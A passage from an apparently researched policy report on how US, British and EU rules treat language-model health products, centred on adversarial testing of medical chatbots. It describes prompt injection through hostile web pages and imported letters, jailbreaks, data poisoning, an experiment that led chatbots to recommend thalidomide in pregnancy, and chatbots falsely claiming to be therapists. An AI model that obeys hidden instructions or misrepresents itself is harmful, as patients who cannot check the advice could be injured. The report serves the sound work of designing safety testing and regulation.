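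In Great Britain, whether a model is a medical device also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer offers it for general purposes and makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if someone develops or adapts it for a medical purpose. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

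### What companies offer and how people use it

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. The company said it supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The same month, Anthropic let some US subscribers connect their health records to Claude. It said Claude could summarize their medical history, explain test results and help them prepare questions for appointments. These descriptions stay close to what the FDA calls patient education, which is not a device function. The agency's examples include software that helps patients think of appropriate questions for their doctor.

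MedTech Dive reports that the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission.

People use chatbots for more than these descriptions suggest. OpenAI said at the launch that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company therefore knows about this use, but the figure includes questions about recipes and exercise, so it doesn't measure how many people wanted a diagnosis. MedTech Dive also cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

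When a salesperson tells customers that a product treats depression, the claim is evidence of the product's intended use, because the salesperson represents the company. It is unclear whether the claim also counts as evidence when a chatbot makes it against its developer's instructions. If it does, an attacker could use a jailbreak to manufacture evidence of a medical purpose, so regulators would at least need to distinguish what a chatbot routinely tells ordinary users from what someone has tricked it into saying.

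The companies' best argument is that a medical encyclopedia does not become a device when readers use it to diagnose themselves. Unlike an encyclopedia, though, a chatbot can apply the information to one person's symptoms and tell her what to do.

### A chatbot asked about chest pain

Suppose a woman asks a general chatbot whether her chest pain comes from her heart, and after a few questions it replies that she has probably strained a muscle. If a company sold an app for this purpose, the FDA would oversee it, because it gives patients diagnoses specific to them. But this chatbot is probably not a medical device in the United States, the EU or Britain, because its maker offers it for writing, coding and general questions.

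Even a dedicated app might avoid regulation if it resembled the symptom checklists that the FDA leaves alone. But a checklist offers a limited set of answers that its maker can review in advance, whereas a chatbot can reassure the woman in words nobody has checked. It is unclear whether the FDA would treat the two alike. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in devices does not settle which generative functions are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out.

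Now suppose the maker adds a line under every answer saying that the chatbot does not give medical advice. This supports the maker's position but changes little, because the chatbot probably wasn't a device anyway. The line would not help much if the company's advertisements showed the chatbot detecting heart attacks, since the FDA considers all the evidence of intent. In its wellness guidance, the agency accepts a wearable sensor for elite athletes. The sensor's maker disclaims any use in diagnosis, but the rest of its labeling and marketing is also about fitness. The MHRA similarly does not accept a disclaimer that contradicts medical claims made elsewhere.

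### A health mode connected to medical records

The company then adds a mode called Health, which imports the woman's records. Displaying her potassium result is not a device function. Explaining what potassium does is patient education, which can be tailored to her age or condition without becoming a device function. But if the chatbot tells her to halve the dose of her blood pressure medicine because her potassium is low, it is recommending a treatment for a particular patient.

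The FDA assesses each function of a product separately. A company that makes conventional software can put a dose calculator in its own module and submit only that module for review. A language model can display information, explain it and recommend a dose in the same conversation, depending on how the user phrases their questions. Training the model to refuse to recommend doses would not reliably separate these functions.

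This is probably the hardest of the six cases. The mode's name and its connection to medical records suggest a medical purpose, but the company says the mode is not for diagnosis or treatment. That statement would be less credible if the mode regularly gave dosing advice and the company did nothing to stop it. European regulators would also have to decide whether promoting a general model for questions about a person's own records gives it a specific medical purpose.

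### The medication assistant

The fictional medication assistant has a clearer purpose, because its maker offers it to patients who want to know about their medicines. The FDA lists software functions for which it does not enforce its device rules, and these include reporting drug interactions to patients based on their diagnosis and current medicines. The maker could argue that the assistant does this.

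But the man on a blood thinner asked whether he could add a supplement. If the assistant answers yes or no, it recommends a treatment decision rather than just reporting information, so it would meet the US definition of a medical device. The company could not safely assume that the FDA would choose not to regulate it, especially since the agency has already identified extra risks in a generative version of a simpler herb and drug app. The company could reduce this risk by having the assistant only quote published interactions and refer the man to a pharmacist. That would make the product less useful, but it would also give a hostile website less influence over his decision.

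In the EU, the assistant would almost certainly be a device, because it uses the patient's own data to look for interactions, as the software in the Philips case did. The MHRA would probably reach the same conclusion, because the company has adapted a general model to a medical purpose. In all three places, the manufacturer would normally be the fifteen-person company that sells the finished product, since the model's supplier does not offer it for this use.

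### A hospital's own tool for clinicians

Suppose a hospital builds a tool on a foundation model to read patients' records and suggest treatments to doctors. In the United States, the tool could meet all four criteria for not being a device if it cited the guidelines it used, showed how they applied to the patient and pointed out missing information. It would count as a device if it interpreted heart tracings or warned of sepsis.

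The fourth criterion may be difficult for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain description of how the software works, what data its developers relied on and how well it performed in validation. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases remains a device partly because its maker does not tell clinicians enough about the training and validation data or the variables behind each recommendation. A hospital that rents a foundation model may not have that information. A citation also does not prove that the model based its answer on the cited source.

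A tool that searches the open web may also fail the criteria, because the FDA expects the medical information to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and a supplement seller's page is not one. Restricting the tool to trusted sources would help the hospital meet the criteria and block the easiest route for indirect injection. But an attacker could still hide instructions in an imported letter, and if the tool is not a device, nobody has to show the FDA how it responds to such a letter.

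The hospital might also rely on an exemption for licensed practitioners who make software only for their own practice. The FDA's example is a doctor who builds a heart recorder and shares it with colleagues in a group practice. The agency does not consider him a manufacturer, so he need not register or submit the recorder for review. A large hospital company is less certain to qualify. In the EU, a hospital can make devices for its own use without the usual certification, but it must meet the general safety requirements and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its needs.

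### An agent that renews prescriptions

Software that renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval, as Doctronic's does in Utah, cannot qualify for the exclusion for clinical decision support because it makes a decision instead of giving a professional a recommendation to review. On a straightforward reading, it is also intended for treating disease, since it determines whether a patient gets more of a medicine.

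A state's permission for software to renew prescriptions, which Utah has given, does not change the federal definition of a device, even if renewal is part of practicing medicine, which US states regulate. A company could argue more convincingly that an agent is not a device if it only collects refill requests and sends them to a doctor, because that is closer to office administration. According to Covington, the FDA's August paper says device regulation may cover some agents and not others, and proposes judging risk partly by how independently the software acts. In the EU and Britain, an agent that decides whether treatment should continue would very probably have a medical purpose.

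### The clearance of UpDoc

The FDA has cleared a product that puts a language model in front of patients. On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA had cleared the product on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281.

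UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A health care provider sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking. The software calculates the next dose from the provider's rules. By default, it cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

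The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc as a class II drug dose calculator. Its predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator in which patients enter data by keypad. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but no clinical tests. The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company make certain changes without a new submission. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires every change under that plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

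The two FDA documents describe a "Conversation Service" and treat voice and chat as ways to enter data, but neither mentions AI or language models. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose.

This seems to conflict with what a Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the August discussion paper. The spokesperson said the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. The article quotes UpDoc's chief executive but doesn't mention the clearance.

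UpDoc and the FDA are most likely counting different things. UpDoc counts any cleared product that contains a language model, while the FDA seems to count only devices whose reviewed medical function relies on generative AI. UpDoc's reviewed function is an ordinary calculation. However, the FDA's definition does not make this distinction. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes it as covering models that generate "derived synthetic content", including text, and a language model talking to a patient plainly generates text. UpDoc's and the FDA's statements can both be true only if "generative AI-enabled device" has a narrower meaning than that definition suggests.

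UpDoc's design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the calculation still depends on what the model records. If a patient reports a reading of 80 and the model enters 180, the algorithm could apply the provider's rules correctly and still raise the dose when it should not. The public documents show that the company tested cybersecurity, but not whether anyone tried to get the model to record false readings during a conversation. The clearance is therefore good evidence that a product with a language model can pass FDA review, but not that the review covered attacks on the model.

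### The critique of intended use

In Europe, the intended purpose also determines where a manufacturer starts its risk management. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) argues that this suits language models badly. It calls the current process forward-walking because the manufacturer defines the use, estimates and reduces its risks, and then monitors the device after sale. Its example is an imaginary tool that reads notes and chest X-rays to help general practitioners decide which patients to refer for suspected lung cancer.

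Some argue that the manufacturer cannot fix a general-purpose model's use in advance, because each doctor's prompt changes it. One doctor asks about cancer, and another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers both, so it is helping to diagnose a disease that nobody evaluated it for.

The risks are also hard to estimate. The tool might invent a symptom that is not in the patient's notes, and the manufacturer cannot calculate how often this will happen across all possible questions, so it would have to rank the risk by severity alone. If it always assumes the worst outcome, the tool may look too dangerous to sell, but if it treats invented symptoms as minor, it will underestimate the danger. More training may remove obvious falsehoods and leave subtle ones. Monitoring after sale may miss them too, because it concentrates on malfunctions and serious injuries, and an invented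 symptom is not a malfunction in the usual sense.

Onitiu and colleagues propose that manufacturers work backward from what the model can do to the uses they can justify. For the lung tool, the manufacturer would find out which questions it handles well, how doctors need to phrase them, and which risks remain after each attempt to reduce them. It would then refine the intended use and keep monitoring the tool in practice. Onitiu and colleagues want this approach to complement the existing process, and acknowledge that it would require more information from the developers of the underlying models.

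The best reply is that they blur the difference between use and intended use. A doctor who asks a cancer tool about an abscess does not change the tool's intended purpose. EU rules already require manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer can also restrict the product, as UpDoc did by keeping its language model out of the dose calculation. A stated purpose also gives testers a standard and a defined set of tasks that a manufacturer can finish testing, whereas working backward from everything a general model can do has no obvious end.

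This reply works well for UpDoc, but less well for a product that lets patients ask anything about their health. The maker of such a product can foresee so much misuse that the stated purpose hardly narrows the risks. The critique is based on a hypothetical tool, so it does not show how often the current process fails in practice. Its approach is still sensible for security, because attackers look for whatever a model can do, regardless of its label. Testers should do the same, and use the intended purpose mainly to judge how much harm a successful attack could cause.

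## Robustness rules for AI in the FDA's proposals and the EU AI Act

Lee and colleagues, who used injected instructions to get chatbots to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, want regulators to mandate adversarial testing. They argue partly that US and European rules contain no adversarial robustness requirement. This is still true of the United States, although the FDA has published two documents that discuss attacks on AI models. It is only partly true of Europe, because the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, requires some medical AI to resist attack, but that requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

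### The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on devices with AI software functions, to supplement its general cybersecurity guidance. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists the threats in the draft:

- data poisoning, in which someone plants false or altered data
- model inversion and theft, in which an attacker infers details of a model or copies it
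- model evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs to deceive the model
- data leakage
- overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones well
- bias that an attacker introduces, for example by manipulating the training data
- performance drift that an attacker causes by changing the underlying data

Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning attack was data poisoning. The list does not name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a web page fits the description of model evasion, because someone wrote it to deceive the model. A maker could read "model evasion" more narrowly, since the term comes from research on classifiers, and test only things like altered scans. If the product was a chatbot, a reviewer who knew about prompt injection would probably object.

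The draft advises makers to describe in their premarket submissions how they will manage these risks. The FDA took comments until April 7, 2025, and there is no clear sign that it has since issued a final version. Even a final version would only make recommendations. For a cyber device, though, Section 524B already requires a reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, so a reviewer could ask about model evasion without waiting for the guidance.

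### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not communicate what evidence the agency expects in submissions. A company therefore cannot fail a review for ignoring the paper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that at least one news roundup mistakenly called it draft guidance.

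The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information that does not point toward any action, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting entirely on its own. The other axis is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

Innolitics reports some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin is high, even though the software doesn't act by itself. Among software that does act by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

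The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It may rate a function as riskier if its users are patients, who are less able to spot a wrong answer. It is also concerned about long conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general information and gradually start telling the user what to do (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

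*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The more independently the software acts, the less chance anyone has to catch a wrong output before it does harm.

That logic works for ordinary errors, but it leaves out how easily an attacker can reach the product. Suppose one medication assistant searches the open web and another reads only a drug reference that its maker controls. They do the same job, so they have the same position on both axes, but the supplement seller can attack only the one that searches the web. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA tells makers to rate exploitability. A similar factor here would help reviewers decide which products most need adversarial testing.

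The paper also does not explain how positions on the grid relate to device classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each would require from the maker, as Covington notes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supported the grid as a concept but asked the FDA to refine it. The agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

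### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA is considering a review before sale modeled on how medicine assesses doctors, because examiners can't test a chatbot on every question any more than they can test a doctor on every case. The maker would run benchmarks, which are standardized tests without real patients, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The second step could range from running the device on old patient records to conducting a prospective clinical study.

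The paper lists ten elements that benchmarks could cover. The device's intended use and risk would determine which ones apply, and the last is only for agents.

| Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | How soon the device recognizes an emergency; false reassurance; sending people to hospital unnecessarily |
| S.2 Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation, drifting off task over many turns; over-refusal |
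| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| E.3 Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
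| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, users' tendency to trust the machine too much |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of the input, long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, human approval before irreversible actions |

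The law firm Wilson Sonsini stresses that the FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone. This is the right choice for testing resistance to attacks, since the maker's instructions, filters and retrieved documents all affect whether an attack succeeds.

### Attacks in S.2 and paraphrases in R.1

Element S.2 is the part of the paper closest to what Lee and colleagues want. R.1 is easy to mistake for it because R.1 has "robustness" in its name.

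To test the medication assistant under R.1, testers would ask about the blood thinner and the supplement many times, varying the wording and putting the prescription list before or after the question, and check that the advice stays the same. They would not search for the most damaging wording. Under S.2, testers would try to make the assistant fail, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page or pleading with it to approve a double dose. In the terms of the assistant's specification, R.1 covers stability and S.2 covers the hostile website, document and user.

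The results can differ greatly. An assistant might give the same correct answer to fifty paraphrases of a question and still obey a hidden instruction. A company that had run only R.1 could truthfully advertise its product as tested for robustness, and a buyer could easily assume the tests included attacks.

S.2's title, "scope maintenance", creates a different difficulty, because an attack can succeed while the assistant stays within its scope. The recipe chatbot plainly leaves its scope when it writes a poem about trains. In the supplement seller's attack, the man asks about a supplement and the assistant gives him wrong advice about that supplement, so it stays within its scope and breaks no obvious rule. Testers who counted a failure only when the assistant left its task would record this attack as harmless. To detect it, they would have to ask questions with known answers, such as those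 for E.1, while an attack is under way.

The FDA would count over-refusal as a failure, so an assistant could not pass by refusing everything, which would otherwise be the easiest way. But makers would still face a hard trade-off under the paper's proposal. Suppose testers try 300 attacks and 300 urgent, legitimate questions on each of two versions of an assistant. The more cautious version falls for 3 attacks and refuses 60 legitimate questions, while the other falls for 12 attacks and refuses 6 legitimate questions.

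Which version is safer depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that out of every 10,000 questions, one comes with an attack and 100 are urgent. The cautious version then prevents 0.03 bad answers, on average, and refuses 18 more urgent questions. It is better only if a successful attack does more than 600 times as much harm as a refusal. If a seller's page affects 100 questions in 10,000, the cautious version prevents three bad answers, and the threshold falls to six times. A pass mark for S.2 would therefore have to be based on a threat model.

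The FDA would expect manufacturers to set their methods and pass marks before testing. Lenz objects that the paper doesn't discuss how manufacturers should determine the design requirements that pass marks are normally based on, and argues that it should do so before discussing risk and testing.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA mainly has in mind published, reusable tests, though makers could also design their own. Published tests suit R.1 because reviewers can use them to compare products, but they suit S.2 badly because developers can train their models on the published attacks. Innolitics reports that the FDA recognizes that public benchmarks can leak into training data and asks whether outside organizations could keep some test sets secret. Secrecy would prevent that kind of training, but a fixed list of attacks still wouldn't show how a model handles an attacker who adapts. In CAISI's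 tests, attacks written for one Claude model worked far more often than the best existing ones. S.2 would be much more informative if it allowed testers to write new attacks for each product.

The paper is stronger on who grades the answers. Graders would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, and Innolitics quotes the FDA as expecting the same when the grader is a language model. That would rule out the most obvious conflict of interest, a developer's model grading its own answers. A model from another company may still have the same blind spots, so clinicians would have to check a sample.

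The realistic trials the FDA describes as following the benchmarks would add little evidence about attacks. In one option, shadow deployment, the device runs in a real clinic but nobody sees its output, so it would face an attack only if one happened to occur. Another option uses trained actors as patients, who could upload a doctored letter or insist on a false claim, but only if the maker wrote that into the script.

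### The FDA's authority to require such tests

The FDA says its paper does not address whether existing law would allow these approaches. Lenz thinks the suggestions for review before sale seem to fit existing processes, while some of those for monitoring after sale may require new authority. If Lenz is right about review before sale, the agency could begin asking for S.2 tests in premarket submissions without action by Congress.

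The law is weaker on repeating the tests. Lenz explains that under the FDA's quality regulation, a design change to a device already on sale triggers new verification. But the developer of a foundation model can change it without the device maker altering anything, and performance can drift without any distinct change. This gap matters because language models need repeated attack tests more than most devices do. A plan for future changes, which the FDA approves along with the device, could cover part of it. The agency also asks whether stronger monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. That trade would depend heavily on the powers in doubt.

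Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a broader worry among some legal experts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The worry is understandable for software that diagnoses and prescribes on its own, because US states regulate the practice of medicine. It has less force against S.2, because whether a product obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is a matter of product safety, whatever job the product does.

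Covington says formal policy could be months or years away and compares it to the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021. The main guidance documents came years later. However, the FDA accepted the first plans for future device changes in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorized them. Requests for attack tests could spread the same way, one submission at a time.

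The FDA is also experimenting with looser requirements. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's TEMPO pilot exempts some digital health products from premarket authorization while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

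Paragraph 4 covers accidents, requiring a system to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Under paragraph 5, which covers attacks, a system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, and inputs designed to make the model err.

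*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches these paragraphs with the terms that machine learning researchers use. Paragraph 4, the robustness requirement, corresponds to non-adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness falls under paragraph 5, which the Act treats as cybersecurity. This split resembles the one between R.1 and S.2, and someone looking for the adversarial robustness rule by searching the Act for "robustness" would start with paragraph 4 instead of paragraph 5.

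So a requirement of the kind Lee and colleagues could not find was on the EU's statute book before they published. What the Act lacks is a clear account of how to satisfy it. Nolte and colleagues identify several problems:

- The Act limits cybersecurity to deliberate attacks, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also includes unintentional causes of harm. A certificate under the older law can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so the mismatch may cause confusion.
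- The requirements apply to whole systems, while researchers mostly study models by themselves.
- Article 15 also requires accuracy, but does not explain what part accuracy plays in measuring robustness or cybersecurity.
- The Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also unclear. It plainly covers a supplement seller who hides text in a web page, but it may not cover a patient who jailbreaks the assistant, because the company has authorized her to use it. The phrase is even harder to apply when a patient pastes in a fake medical bulletin in good faith, because the forger is a third party but never interacts with the system.

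Companies also have no agreed measure of resilience. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Most companies will want to rely on harmonised standards, technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

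Article 15 doesn't mention adversarial testing as a method either. A company could in principle use the system's design alone to argue that it is resilient. That argument would be weak for a language model, because nobody can yet prove that such a model will ignore hidden instructions, and an assessor would have good reason to ask for test results.

### When Article 15 will apply to medical devices

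A medical device with AI is high-risk under the Act's product safety rules if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device must be assessed by an outside organization, called a notified body. Software in class IIa or above normally needs this assessment, while class I software generally doesn't. For devices that meet both conditions, the Act ties the AI requirements to the usual assessment before sale, which would make resistance to attack a precondition for selling them.

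The rules for these products were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027. In late 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, partly because the standards were late, and the European Parliament and Council adopted the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as August 2, 2028. The rules for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, will apply from December 2, 2027.

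Medical devices remain subject to the Act's direct requirements after the amendments. Annex I of the Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. Products under Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, while for products under Section B, the EU is to write corresponding requirements into each product's own law. The final text keeps the Medical Devices Regulation in Section A. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments did move the machinery regulation to Section B.

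But the Commission can now limit individual requirements of the AI Act where a law in Section A already gives equivalent protection. Orrick says it must adopt rules on this by August 2, 2028, the same day the requirements take effect. Equivalence would be hard to show for attacks on models. The Medical Devices Regulation requires protection against unauthorized access, but the supplement seller only edits his own website and needs no access to the assistant.

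The Commission's separate reform of the device rules, proposed in December 2025 and still under negotiation, could matter more. It would move medical devices to Section B, so Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Even if devices stayed in Section A, the new Rule 11 could have a similar effect, because any product it moved down to class I would stop being high-risk under the product safety rules, which would also end the duty to resist attacks.

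A high-risk system that is on the market before the requirements take effect must meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch in July 2028 and avoid Article 15 for some time. Most such companies will want to replace the underlying language model within a year or two, so it will matter whether that counts as a significant change.

### Article 55 and general-purpose models

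Article 55 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must also evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

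The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them by October 2026. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

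Article 55 answers Lee and colleagues' complaint only to a small extent. The testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on it. The definition includes serious effects on public health, so a developer might have to consider whether someone could use one hidden instruction to mislead a million patients. But it is hard to read the definition as requiring a developer to check whether a chatbot recommends thalidomide to one pregnant woman. No authority has to approve the results before release, so Article 55 is also not a precondition in the way that a device assessment is.

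### Which rules reach the assistant and the chatbot

The medication assistant would probably be a medical device in both the EU and the United States, and the plain chatbot in neither.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Medication assistant | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | In force | Applies if the assistant is a device that needs premarket review | Does not apply |
| FDA's draft guidance of 2025 | No clear sign of a final version | Would recommend managing attacks on the model | Would not apply |
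| Element S.2 | An idea for discussion | Would apply if it became policy | Would not apply |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to devices from August 2, 2028 | Applies if the assistant still needs a notified body | Does not apply |
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Applies to the developer of the underlying model, if it has systemic risk | Applies to the chatbot's developer, if the model has systemic risk |

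The assistant would rank fairly high on the FDA's grid because it tells a patient what to do, a wrong answer could cause serious bleeding, and he can't easily check the answer. The chatbot that tells a woman her chest pain is probably a strained muscle would rank at least as high, judging by what it says. But the FDA's paper covers only functions that meet the legal definition of a device, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out, so the grid would not apply to her conversation. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

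If regulators decided that the chatbot's Health mode was a medical device, its maker might have to show that the mode resists a hidden instruction in an imported letter. Ordinary chats could remain exempt from that testing, even though a user could upload the same letter there and get an answer from the same model.

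## Should testing come before deployment? The argument, premise by premise

A regulator that makes adversarial testing a precondition must decide how the results affect a company's right to sell. Under a disclosure rule, the company must test the product and report the results, but it can sell the product even if the results are poor. If the regulator sets a pass mark, the company can't sell the product until the results meet it. Under conditional entry, the company can start selling after lighter testing if it accepts conditions, such as monitoring the product and stopping sales if a serious problem appears.

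### What each precondition would require

For the fictional medication assistant, the three versions might look like this.

| | Disclosure rule | Pass mark | Conditional entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Attack the assistant through web pages, letters and user messages, and report every result | The same tests, with success rates below limits set in advance | A short test for the most dangerous failures, and a monitoring plan |
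| Who tests | The company's staff or a firm it hires | A tester independent of the company | The company, with outside clinicians reviewing a sample of real answers |
| After a poor result | The company may sell, but buyers can see the result | The company must fix the assistant and take the test again | The regulator limits or suspends sales |
| After a change of model | Test again and update the report | Pass again | Test again on a fixed schedule and after each change |

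Like a disclosure rule, the FDA's advice on penetration testing sets no passing score. But the agency can refuse a device if the evidence is inadequate, so in practice the pass mark depends on the reviewer's judgment. A pure disclosure rule would leave the decision to buyers. That might work for hospitals with security staff, but few patients will read a test report before asking a clinical AI about a supplement. Publishing working attacks would also help attackers, so the public report would have to give their success rates but omit their wording.

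A numerical pass mark is hard to set because an assistant can meet the intended standard and still fail the test. Suppose the assistant must withstand all 300 attempts to attack it through a hostile web page, which would support a claim that such attacks succeed at most about 1% of the time. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.5% would still fail the test 78% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about 0.035%. The regulator could allow two failures, but the testers would then need about 630 attempts to support the same claim.

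A company could also take the test repeatedly and submit only a passing result. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Fixing pass marks in advance, which Hall Render says the FDA contemplates, wouldn't prevent this, so the regulator would also need to see every test the company had run.

The company benefits if its product is tested with weak attacks, especially when a poor result would block a sale, so independent testing matters most when the product must reach a pass mark. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether qualified outside organizations could keep the test sets, run parts of the assessment or grade the answers.

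### Changes that would trigger a new test

A product like the assistant can change after its launch. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the method of retrieving documents, the safety filters and the user interface. The FDA is considering a range of controls, from requiring only an internal record for some changes to requiring the agency's permission in advance for others.

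For the assistant, the required test could depend on whether a change affects an attacker's chances of success. The company would only need to record a new color scheme. If it rewrote the system prompt or a filter, it could rerun its automated attacks overnight. If it let patients upload photographs, it would need a new threat model because an attacker could hide instructions in an image. A new underlying model would require the full set of tests.

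Retesting can leave patients exposed by delaying fixes. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group, warned the FDA that constant resubmissions could lead companies to delay safe and essential updates. Suppose the company discovers that sellers are using a new attack, and its supplier releases a model that resists it. If the company must retest for two months before switching, patients will use the weaker model during that time. A sensible rule would let the company install an urgent fix after a quick automated test and finish the full tests afterwards. The FDA could approve this procedure in a plan for future changes, but the company would have to submit that plan with its original application.

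The supplier might also change the model without telling anyone. In 2024, Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed performance test every night to catch such changes. Adding a few hundred stored attacks to that test would cost little.

### The argument for a mandate

Lee and colleagues want regulators to mandate adversarial testing, but it takes a longer argument to get from their experiments to a legal duty:

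1. Manipulated advice can seriously harm people who cannot check it.
2. Realistic attackers have a motive and a means of access.
3. Testing before release finds weaknesses that can be reduced.
4. Developers will not test enough unless someone requires it.
5. The gain exceeds the cost of delay, over-refusal, the burden on small companies, and patients turning to unregulated chatbots.

The argument can succeed for one product and fail for another, because most of its premises depend on what the product does and what data it takes as input.

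### Harm to people who cannot check the advice

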